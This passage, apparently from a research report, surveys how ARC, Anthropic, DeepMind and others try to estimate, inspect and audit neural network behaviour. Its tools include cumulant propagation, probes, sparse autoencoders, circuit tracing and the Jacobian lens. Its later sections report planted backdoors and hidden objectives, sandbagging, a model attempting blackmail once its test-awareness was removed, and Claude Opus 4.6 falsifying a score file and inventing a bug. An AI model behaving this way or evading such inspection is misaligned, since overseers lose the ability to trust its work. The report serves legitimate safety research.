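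This first version fails because π can simply contain the network's average output, which G then copies. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average output in a context drawn at random. π may depend on the weights but not on c, and there are normally far too many contexts for π to list an answer for each. The matching sampling principle keeps the other conditions and replaces the second with

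average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)],

where M has the weights θ. ARC does not ask for accuracy in every context, because c could encode an arbitrary program about which π contains nothing.

The principle requires G only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose the output depends on ten input bits with no pattern, and G can check 512 of the 1,024 cases in the time allowed. If G counts the rest as evenly split, its squared error will be only a few times lower than sampling's. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

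An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC's "train and explain" version adds an algorithm that runs alongside training to produce the explanation. This algorithm receives the same random choices as training and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small increase compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

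### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is more efficient than sampling for one family of networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, consists only of linear layers with a function such as ReLU between them. Every layer has n neurons and no biases, and each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Each input is a list of n independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the weights of one such network.

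Random weights make each layer's statistics predictable. A neuron in a wide network adds up many weakly related numbers, none of which dominates, so its sum is close to normally distributed. Interval bounds have to ignore the cancellation between terms with random signs, but an estimate can count on it. If a neuron's sum has mean μ and standard deviation σ and is exactly normal, the average output of its ReLU is

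μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 0 this is about 0.4σ. One can therefore get a neuron's average output from two numbers without running the network at all.

The sums are exactly normal in the first layer but not in later layers, where the neurons are also slightly correlated. Wu and colleagues correct for this with cumulants, statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and the covariances between pairs of neurons. Third-order cumulants measure skewness and its equivalent for three neurons together. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order upwards are zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far the true distribution is from normal.

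A small example shows what each order adds. Suppose the input z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, h₁ = ReLU(z), h₂ = ReLU(−z), and the next neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

| Statistics used for h₁ and h₂ | Estimated average of the next neuron |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.153 |
| The same and third-order cumulants | 0.165 |
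| True average | 0.167 |

With the means alone, the neuron's sum is about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Adding the variances allows the sum to be positive some of the time, but treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. One of them is always 0, so their total varies less than this assumes, and the covariance accounts for the difference. The third order then corrects for the total's skew.

Cumulant propagation does this for a whole network, layer by layer:

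1. It starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At a linear layer, it computes the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the incoming numbers. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At a ReLU, it replaces the function with the polynomial that fits it best under the estimated normal distribution, and works out the cumulants of the result. Errors enter here, because it drops everything above some order K.
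4. At the output, it returns the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

Dropping high-order cumulants is safe when the weights are random and the network is wide. If a neuron adds n independent terms, each of size about 1/√n, its third cumulant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and its fourth in proportion to 1/n. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once don't shrink like this between layers, so Wu and colleagues compute them more carefully. When they left out this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

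### How much better than sampling

For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof assumes that the depth stays fixed as the width grows, that the activation functions are polynomials rather than ReLU, and that the squared error is at most about 1/n². The error is averaged over random draws of the weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee this accuracy for any particular network.

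Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, so a deeper network has to be wider for the method to work equally well. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small. The program also often takes longer to run than sampling, because Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations and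 did little to optimise its speed.

The advantage grows for rare events, which matter most for safety. In another test, the networks had three ReLU layers, and the last layer indicated whether a neuron's sum exceeded 3. The cumulant method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in that many samples, so sampling would nearly always estimate its probability as zero. The cumulant method's typical error for such events was under 30% of the true probability. The method beat every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower.

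### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, invited the public to improve on these results. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates each neuron's average output within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, which is counted as at least a set minimum. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

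The networks in the warm-up round had eight layers of 256 neurons, and variants of ARC's cumulant method appeared to do best. The organisers raised the depth to 32 layers for Phase 1. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

Some of those entrants had greatly improved sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes programs that replace random inputs with about 66,000 directions, arranged in opposite pairs and spread as evenly as possible. Its author was a participant who used a language model to digest the other entrants' reports. A leading mechanistic estimator had about eight times the squared error of this structured sampling on the same networks. The team behind it got further by combining the two approaches. It used cumulants to estimate the averages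 at layer 9, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the differences to correct the final sampled averages. This reduced the squared error by about 18%.

For Phase 2 the organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, lowering the ratio of depth to width (L/n) from 1/8 to 1/64, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. As in Phase 1, the compute budget is enough to run about 65,000 inputs. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports a cumulant-based program that scored about 200 times better than sampling and ranked around tenth in September. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget, so much of the work went into reducing the compute it required. Claude wrote all the code, and some of the constants were fitted to eight of the public networks.

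Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and a participant says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The final ranking will use networks that entrants have not seen. The public results so far suggest that mechanistic methods do far better than sampling on wide, fairly shallow random networks and worse on deep, narrow ones. The matching sampling principle is only that a good enough method exists, so these results don't refute it, but nobody has published such a method for 32-layer networks.

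### After training starts

We know the exact distribution of a network's weights only at initialisation, when the developer chooses it. Training starts from there, so ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares estimating the behaviour of randomly initialised networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step is a way to update the estimator's information after each step of training.

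High-order relationships that are negligible in a random network can become important after training. Suppose 19 neurons independently take the values 1 or −1 with equal probability, and training makes a twentieth equal to their product. Any 19 of the 20 neurons are independent, so all joint cumulants below the twentieth order are zero. An estimator that stops at the fourth order would treat all 20 as independent and predict that their product is −1 half the time, when it is always 1.

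ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which high-order relationships to track. The advice might describe a new, more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

By the end of 2025, the furthest ARC had got with trained weights was to study a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants the largest ones. ARC instead approximates the function before the final activation by a polynomial in the inputs and stores its coefficients as the explanation. It believes software could learn these coefficients during training. Computing the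 average output from them requires summing an infinite series. Brute force is enough if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but ARC was still looking for a faster method for other cases.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16. They did this by reducing an estimate, computed from the weights, of the difference between the two networks. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights move away from their random initial values.

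### Rare outputs of small language models

The best method in earlier work on trained transformers still depends on finding examples of the behaviour. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how often small language models with one, two or four layers give a particular token the highest score on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. They measured the true rates with about four billion runs and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

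One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, draws them more often, and then corrects for the oversampling. If it draws an input 1,000 times as often as that input would normally occur, it gives each draw a thousandth of the normal weight. The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal values, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token, even if no run did.

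Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Importance sampling can find a rare behaviour if small changes to the input bring the model gradually closer to it, but it would probably miss a backdoor that has no detectable effect until the whole trigger is present. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of the failure, but it assumes that the model's internal values follow the same pattern in the tail as elsewhere, and a backdoor could also break that assumption.

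### ARC's plans under Christiano

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director that year, says ARC's research rests on two bets. The first is essentially the no-coincidence principle, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds.

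He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks ARC is worth the risk because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few other projects would still help in that case. If the approach is wrong, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That makes it easier to judge than most long-term research programmes, although ARC itself will decide whether it has failed.

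In a reply to a comment on the post, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Explaining the ones in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models (one has 432 weights), would be "a huge milestone". ARC plans to hire someone to automate more of the research with language models. It is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

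### Averages, real inputs and the detector

Even if ARC succeeded, its estimates would be averages, and safety sometimes depends on a single case. The matching sampling principle averages the error over contexts, and the "train and explain" version also averages it over the random choices made in training. But someone who picks the weights deliberately can look for a network on which the estimator is wrong. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it does. A network scrambled like this would defeat any estimator that had only the finished weights. ARC's answer is again to follow the training, which a buyer with only the finished weights can't do.

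The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable, because a solution to the "train and explain" version would already guarantee accurate estimates on average over the randomness of training. Requiring a check could mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

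Averaging over inputs can also hide a backdoor, because one with a rare enough trigger barely affects the average. ARC's scheme deals with this by searching for distributions on which the model does badly. Nobody can sample from some of these distributions. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can factorise. ARC wants to train this behaviour away without knowing the factors, so its estimator would have to work with a mathematical description of such inputs.

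The inputs to the random networks also followed a known formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning the distribution of inputs from data while analysing the network mechanistically. For example, if the inputs come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from samples and use it to calculate the network's average output. The argument for trusting samples here is that training may have shaped the network to deceive people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. This is reasonable for ordinary requests, but attackers choose inputs to cause failures, and an agent's later inputs depend partly on its own earlier actions. ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

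Finally, even a perfect estimate of C(M(x)) is useful only if the detector C recognises catastrophic outputs. A model more capable than its detector could produce a catastrophic output that C labels as harmless, and training against the estimate would then reward such outputs. One commenter on Christiano's post argues that a network's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in that computation matter to people. Christiano suggests estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, but concedes that this would miss a takeover that left no evidence. ARC once hoped to catch such cases by detecting when an output looks good for an unusual reason, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has formulated this idea as a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

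## What transparency tools can and cannot show

A developer who can neither prove nor estimate how a network will behave can still inspect its internals for signs of danger. Inspection needs no formal specification, and researchers already use it on models far too large for any verifier. Whether it can also justify trusting a model depends on how often it misses a danger.

### Inspection before deployment

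The alignment researcher Daniel Filan set out an ambitious version of this idea in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). Developers would examine a finished system and hold it back if they found that it could cause human extinction and might try to. Filan assumes that good results in training guarantee little, because nobody can simulate every situation a powerful system will meet, such as everything the head of Amazon might face. He wants developers to find the danger before the system acts in the world. He doesn't think it is enough to build slightly stronger systems one after another and fix problems as they appear, because a system a little more capable than people might cause problems that weaker ones showed no sign of.

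Verifying a network's safety with transparency tools requires definitions that developers can apply before the network runs. This rules out defining an agent as anything whose behaviour people can best predict by assuming that it pursues a goal, because someone would have to watch the behaviour first. Filan concedes that nobody has a satisfactory computational definition of "belief" or "optimisation", and that extracting the necessary information from a typical network might take more than polynomial time.

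When a reader asked whether such a filter could catch every unsafe system, Filan answered that the tools might return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and that the question was how often they would return "don't know". A verifier that abstains when it cannot find a proof uses the same strategy, but these tools rely on a person's understanding of the network instead of a proof. Unlike a sound verifier's "verified", which is never wrong, an "OK" can be wrong if the person who studied the network misunderstood it.

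Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the research was worthwhile but doubted that it would work as a filter, mainly because of the cost. Training an image classifier on a standard collection of photographs cost about $50 at the time. Shah estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years on understanding one such classifier. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. He acknowledged that including the cost of the data might reduce this ratio by a factor of ten.

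The ratio of the cost of understanding a network to the cost of training it could fall as networks grow. One estimate from the same discussion is that training cost grows as the number of weights to the power 1.6. If the cost of understanding grows only in proportion to the number of weights, a network a thousand times larger would cost about $3 million to train and $2.5 billion to understand, so the ratio would fall to about 800. Shah expected the cost of understanding to grow faster than the number of weights. Filan replied that later efforts benefit from the findings of earlier ones.

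AI systems have since taken over some of the work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, identifies parts of a model and uses an AI system to work out what they mean. This makes Shah's figure out of date, but it does not meet Filan's condition that people must make a machine-learning system transparent and verify it before using it to inspect other systems.

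Shah's other objections don't depend on cost. People understand image classifiers partly because they already have concepts such as "wheel" and "fur", and they may lack the concepts that a superhuman system uses. Any simplified account of a network also leaves out details, which may include the dangerous ones. Programmers understand the code they write and still leave bugs in it. Shah concluded that trying to decide whether an arbitrary network is deceptive is hopeless, and that developers should instead use training methods that avoid producing deceptive networks. Filan replied that developers who believe they have such a method will still want to check whether it worked.

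### Probes

Inside a transformer, each position in the text has a list of thousands of numbers, which every layer updates. These numbers are the model's activity, and researchers use transparency tools to try to work out what they represent.

A probe tests for one concept. Researchers collect examples with and without it, record the activity a on each, and fit a weighted sum

w·a + b

that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The output is one number per text or per token. To measure a probe's accuracy, researchers run it on new labelled examples and count its misses and false alarms. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works.

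In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in a language model with 70 billion weights. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised an alarm, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that caught 95 of them would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

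A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In the two-pixel network, when the left pixel is at least as bright as the right one, h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂, so a probe on the two neurons can recover the right pixel's brightness exactly. But the score for "light" on these images is 2x₁, so the right pixel doesn't affect the answer. Each probe also measures only the concept its makers chose, so a probe for deception would not detect, for example, a model's plan to copy itself without deceiving anyone.

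### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. Because of superposition, single neurons seldom correspond to single concepts, so the method looks for combinations of them. It trains a small additional network that converts the activity a into a much longer list f of features and then back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)  and  â = Vf + c.

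Training minimises the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty keeps all but a few features at zero for any given token. Researchers then label each feature, by hand or with a language model, based on the texts where it is strongest. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. The output for a new text is a short list of labelled features with their strengths.

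One measure of fidelity is the share of the activity's variance that â reproduces. In Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders reproduced at least 65%. Variance counts squared differences, so if 35% is missing, the typical error is about 59% as large as the typical variation in the activity. A stricter test replaces a with â and measures how much worse the model becomes. OpenAI ran this test on GPT-4 in 2024 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. Losing the activity that â failed to reproduce made the model's predictions only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

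An autoencoder can also miss some of a model's features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found about 3% of them. A concept that rarely occurs in the autoencoder's training data is less likely to get its own feature, and a backdoor's trigger may be such a concept.

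In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Probes may therefore be better for detecting a danger that someone can name and illustrate with examples. The advantage of autoencoders is that they can help researchers work out what to look for.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To trace these connections, researchers at Anthropic built a substitute for a language model that replaces its neurons with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and draw the result as a graph. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature, which together with the "capital"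 feature activates the "Austin" feature.

In this work, published in March 2025, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original model on about half of a varied set of texts, and the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To make a graph add up, the researchers insert error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and the graph does not explain where these errors come from. Unlike a compact proof, which must bound the effect of everything its explanation omits, a graph provides no such bound.

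A circuit may also be correct only for the inputs that researchers examined. Suppose someone studies the two-pixel network using only images whose right pixel is at least as bright as the left. The neuron h₂ is then always 0, so h₁ alone reproduces the network's output exactly on these images. For the image (0.8, 0.4), however, h₁ alone gives "light" a score of 1.2 instead of 1.6, and the answer changes to "dark". The sampled circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked in image classifiers failed in a similar way.

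### How hard circuits are to find

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network is fully known. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons, and any of them might be the circuit. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed this search for ReLU networks without attention in a paper presented in 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They used many definitions of a circuit, such as a set of neurons that can produce the network's answer by itself, or one whose removal changes the answer.

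Most of these circuit searches are intractable. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit with at most k neurons gives the network's answer on a single input. Several of the problems stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and even approximate answers can be hard to find. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit is difficult in the same way as ordinary verification, because a single input could refute it.

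Adolfi and colleagues also found that some useful questions are easy to answer. For example, one can delete neurons one at a time and stop just before the answer would change. This takes at most one check per neuron, and the remaining circuit gives the right answer on that input and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. It may also contain many neurons it doesn't need. As with verification, the hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Sparse models of the kind OpenAI trained, for instance, have smaller circuits. But because of these results, we can't assume that a circuit found by a practical method is the smallest or the only one.

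### Reading the words a model could say

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's current activity makes it more likely to produce, now or later. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder and needs no labelling.

Let h be the activity at some layer and position. A small change to h alters the activity in the last layer at the same position and all later ones, and the rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over positions and over 1,000 texts to get a single table J for each layer. The lens then computes

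softmax(U norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the numbers and U is the table with which the model itself turns its final activity into scores for tokens. The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency to say a word.

Changing the patterns that the lens reads can change what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. The swap showed that the model was using this information, which a probe alone cannot establish.

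The lens covers only a small part of the model's activity, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. Around 25 of the lens's word patterns are active at any moment, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each position in a range of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But with the heaviest removal, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on problems that required two reasoning steps without writing them out.

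A model can use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a story set in the past, it predicted past-tense words, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

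The lens has other limits. It has patterns only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words. A list containing two people's names and "betray" would not show who betrays whom. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some later ones make no sense to the researchers. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a given computation will pass through the J-space, and they say a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not.

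An experiment on honesty suggests how much the lens can account for. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without interruptions. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it admits to having fabricated a software bug. Removing the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on patterns the lens could identify. On a test with deceptive instructions, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 such patterns raised it only to 0.23. The rest of that improvement depended on other words or on something the lens doesn't capture.

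### Finding something and finding nothing

If a tool finds a suspicious pattern, researchers can test the finding by removing the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and by looking for the same behaviour on other prompts. One confirmed case is enough to show that the model has the flaw.

An unconfirmed finding is weaker evidence, because the same word can mean different things. "Fake" appeared in the lens output while Sonnet 4.5 read a staged scenario, while Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had invented, and while Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug. Only in the third case was the model being dishonest. An alarm triggered by every appearance of "fake" would also flag models that were rightly suspicious.

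A clean result from a transparency tool is more reassuring when the tool has a low miss rate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool misses 5% of hidden objectives, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.6%. If it misses half, the chance is still about 5%, and if it misses 90%, it is about 9%. A developer who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell how much a clean result lowers the chance. For a backdoor hidden cryptographically, the miss rate of every efficient inspection may be close to 100%.

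Repeating an inspection helps only if the misses are independent from one inspection to the next. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose this means that the tool can detect nine concepts in ten, and detects each of those in 90% of inspections. The chance of missing a randomly chosen concept is then 19% in one inspection and about 10% over three. More inspections never bring it below 10%, because the tool cannot detect the remaining tenth of concepts at all.

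### Audits of models with planted flaws

To measure how often inspection misses flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, so they plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit of this kind in March 2025. They trained a model to believe that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to exploit these biases and conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the team that could only query the model did not. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The audit therefore shows that access to the weights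 and training data helps, but not how much the transparency tools contributed.

Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the planted objective. When the researchers applied the logit lens, an older method that omits the correction J, to the model with the objective, they found neither word. However, they knew which words to count. A team without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from a list dominated by ordinary words like "assistant" and "chat".

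Another test of the lens used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" ranked high in the lens's output at the start of the model's responses. Safety training after the model learned to cheat weakened this signal but did not remove it. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of a problem at any stage of training. An auditor who tried only those requests would have missed the problem, so a tool's miss rate also depends on the prompts.

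A December 2025 audit by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was less encouraging. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test of ability) under certain conditions, and another team tried to work out which ones. The second team could query the models, examine their internal activity and train them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, even with only one correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Such training may still help developers find out what a model can do, even if it doesn't show whether the model was hiding anything.

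AuditBench, which Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, allows larger comparisons. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the model doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Transparency tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Behaviours taught through documents were easier to find than those taught through examples of the behaviour.

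A tool with a perfect score on such a benchmark could still have a fairly high miss rate. If it found the flaw in all 56 models, and the models were independent, one could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of such flaws. But if the tool tends to find a behaviour in either all the models that have it or none of them, the 56 models amount to only 14 independent trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 19%.

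Both figures apply only to flaws like the planted ones. A flaw that develops over a long training run may look different from one that researchers plant in a short run. Questioning a model could also work less well in practice than in these audits because, as one commenter on a post by Nanda notes, AI companies put much more effort into shaping what a commercial model says than researchers put into a test model. Examining a model's internal activity could therefore be relatively more useful in practice than the audits suggest.

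### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's doubts

Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would very likely find tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerabilities to attack and other problems. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He mainly argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can be informative but is unreliable.

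About ten days later, Nanda (2025) replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research would not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, by looking inside them or by any other method. He suggests that "highly reliable" could roughly mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda once accepted the argument that a deceptive AI can fake its answers but will find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He now thinks this argument holds internal methods to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Superposition and errors in existing tools limit what inspection can establish, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

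Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* to refute the claim that transparency tools are the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction when he saw that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. Both want more work on the tools. Amodei talks about finding most problems, while Nanda's standard requires ruling out nearly all of them. Nanda also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might find something better.

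For Nanda, the central difficulty is proving a negative. He asks how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure of not having missed a mechanism for deception, and whether 99% or 99.99% would be enough. A commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. One reader rejected this for "understanding" in its present sense, because an autoencoder's features may carry information that is missing from their labels, so people may believe they understand a part when they don't. This reader might accept the idea under a stricter definition, but worried that many rules that each make sense could still combine into something unexpected. Another reader agreed with the proposal in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even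 the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain.

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how the team now favors work that researchers can test on current models, using measurable tasks connected to safety. In one of his examples, a study of a Claude Sonnet model, simply adding a pattern to the model's activity worked better than more complicated methods.

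The Jacobian lens brings Amodei's goal closer, because it can detect content missing from the model's output on ordinary prompts with little compute. It doesn't resolve Nanda's objection, because over 90% of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, and nobody has measured how often dangerous reasoning takes place there.

### When a model recognises a test

Inspecting a model's internals is already useful for judging whether behavioural tests measure what they appear to. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario where it manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so by the usual calculation the rate should be below about 1.7%. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model stated in 71% of runs that the situation was a test.

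The researchers then removed the patterns for words of this kind. The model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. The original statistics were correct, but they applied only to situations the model took to be a test. In most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion was not the only reason for its good behaviour. Removing the patterns may have had other effects, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail in a real office.

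The paper also applies the lens to episodes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug, and "panic" appeared just as it decided to invent one. In a third, it replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so, and "secret" appeared. The misconduct was already visible in the model's actions, but the lens added evidence that these were not innocent mistakes, which matters when developers decide what to fix.

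### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read that text or have another model read it. Nanda considers this one of the most promising ways to watch for bad intentions. He expects a model working at the limit of its ability to need the text for intermediate steps, so it would have difficulty leaving important reasoning out. The J-space experiments support this, since removing J-space patterns lowered Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

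But the same experiments show that models do some reasoning without writing it down, and the amount they can do this way may grow. One commenter who agreed with most of Nanda's post still thought it reasonably likely that the most dangerous future models would reason in a form that people can't read. In 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. If this continues, developers will also lose readable reasoning as one of the few things they can compare with the output of probes, autoencoders and lenses to find what those tools miss.
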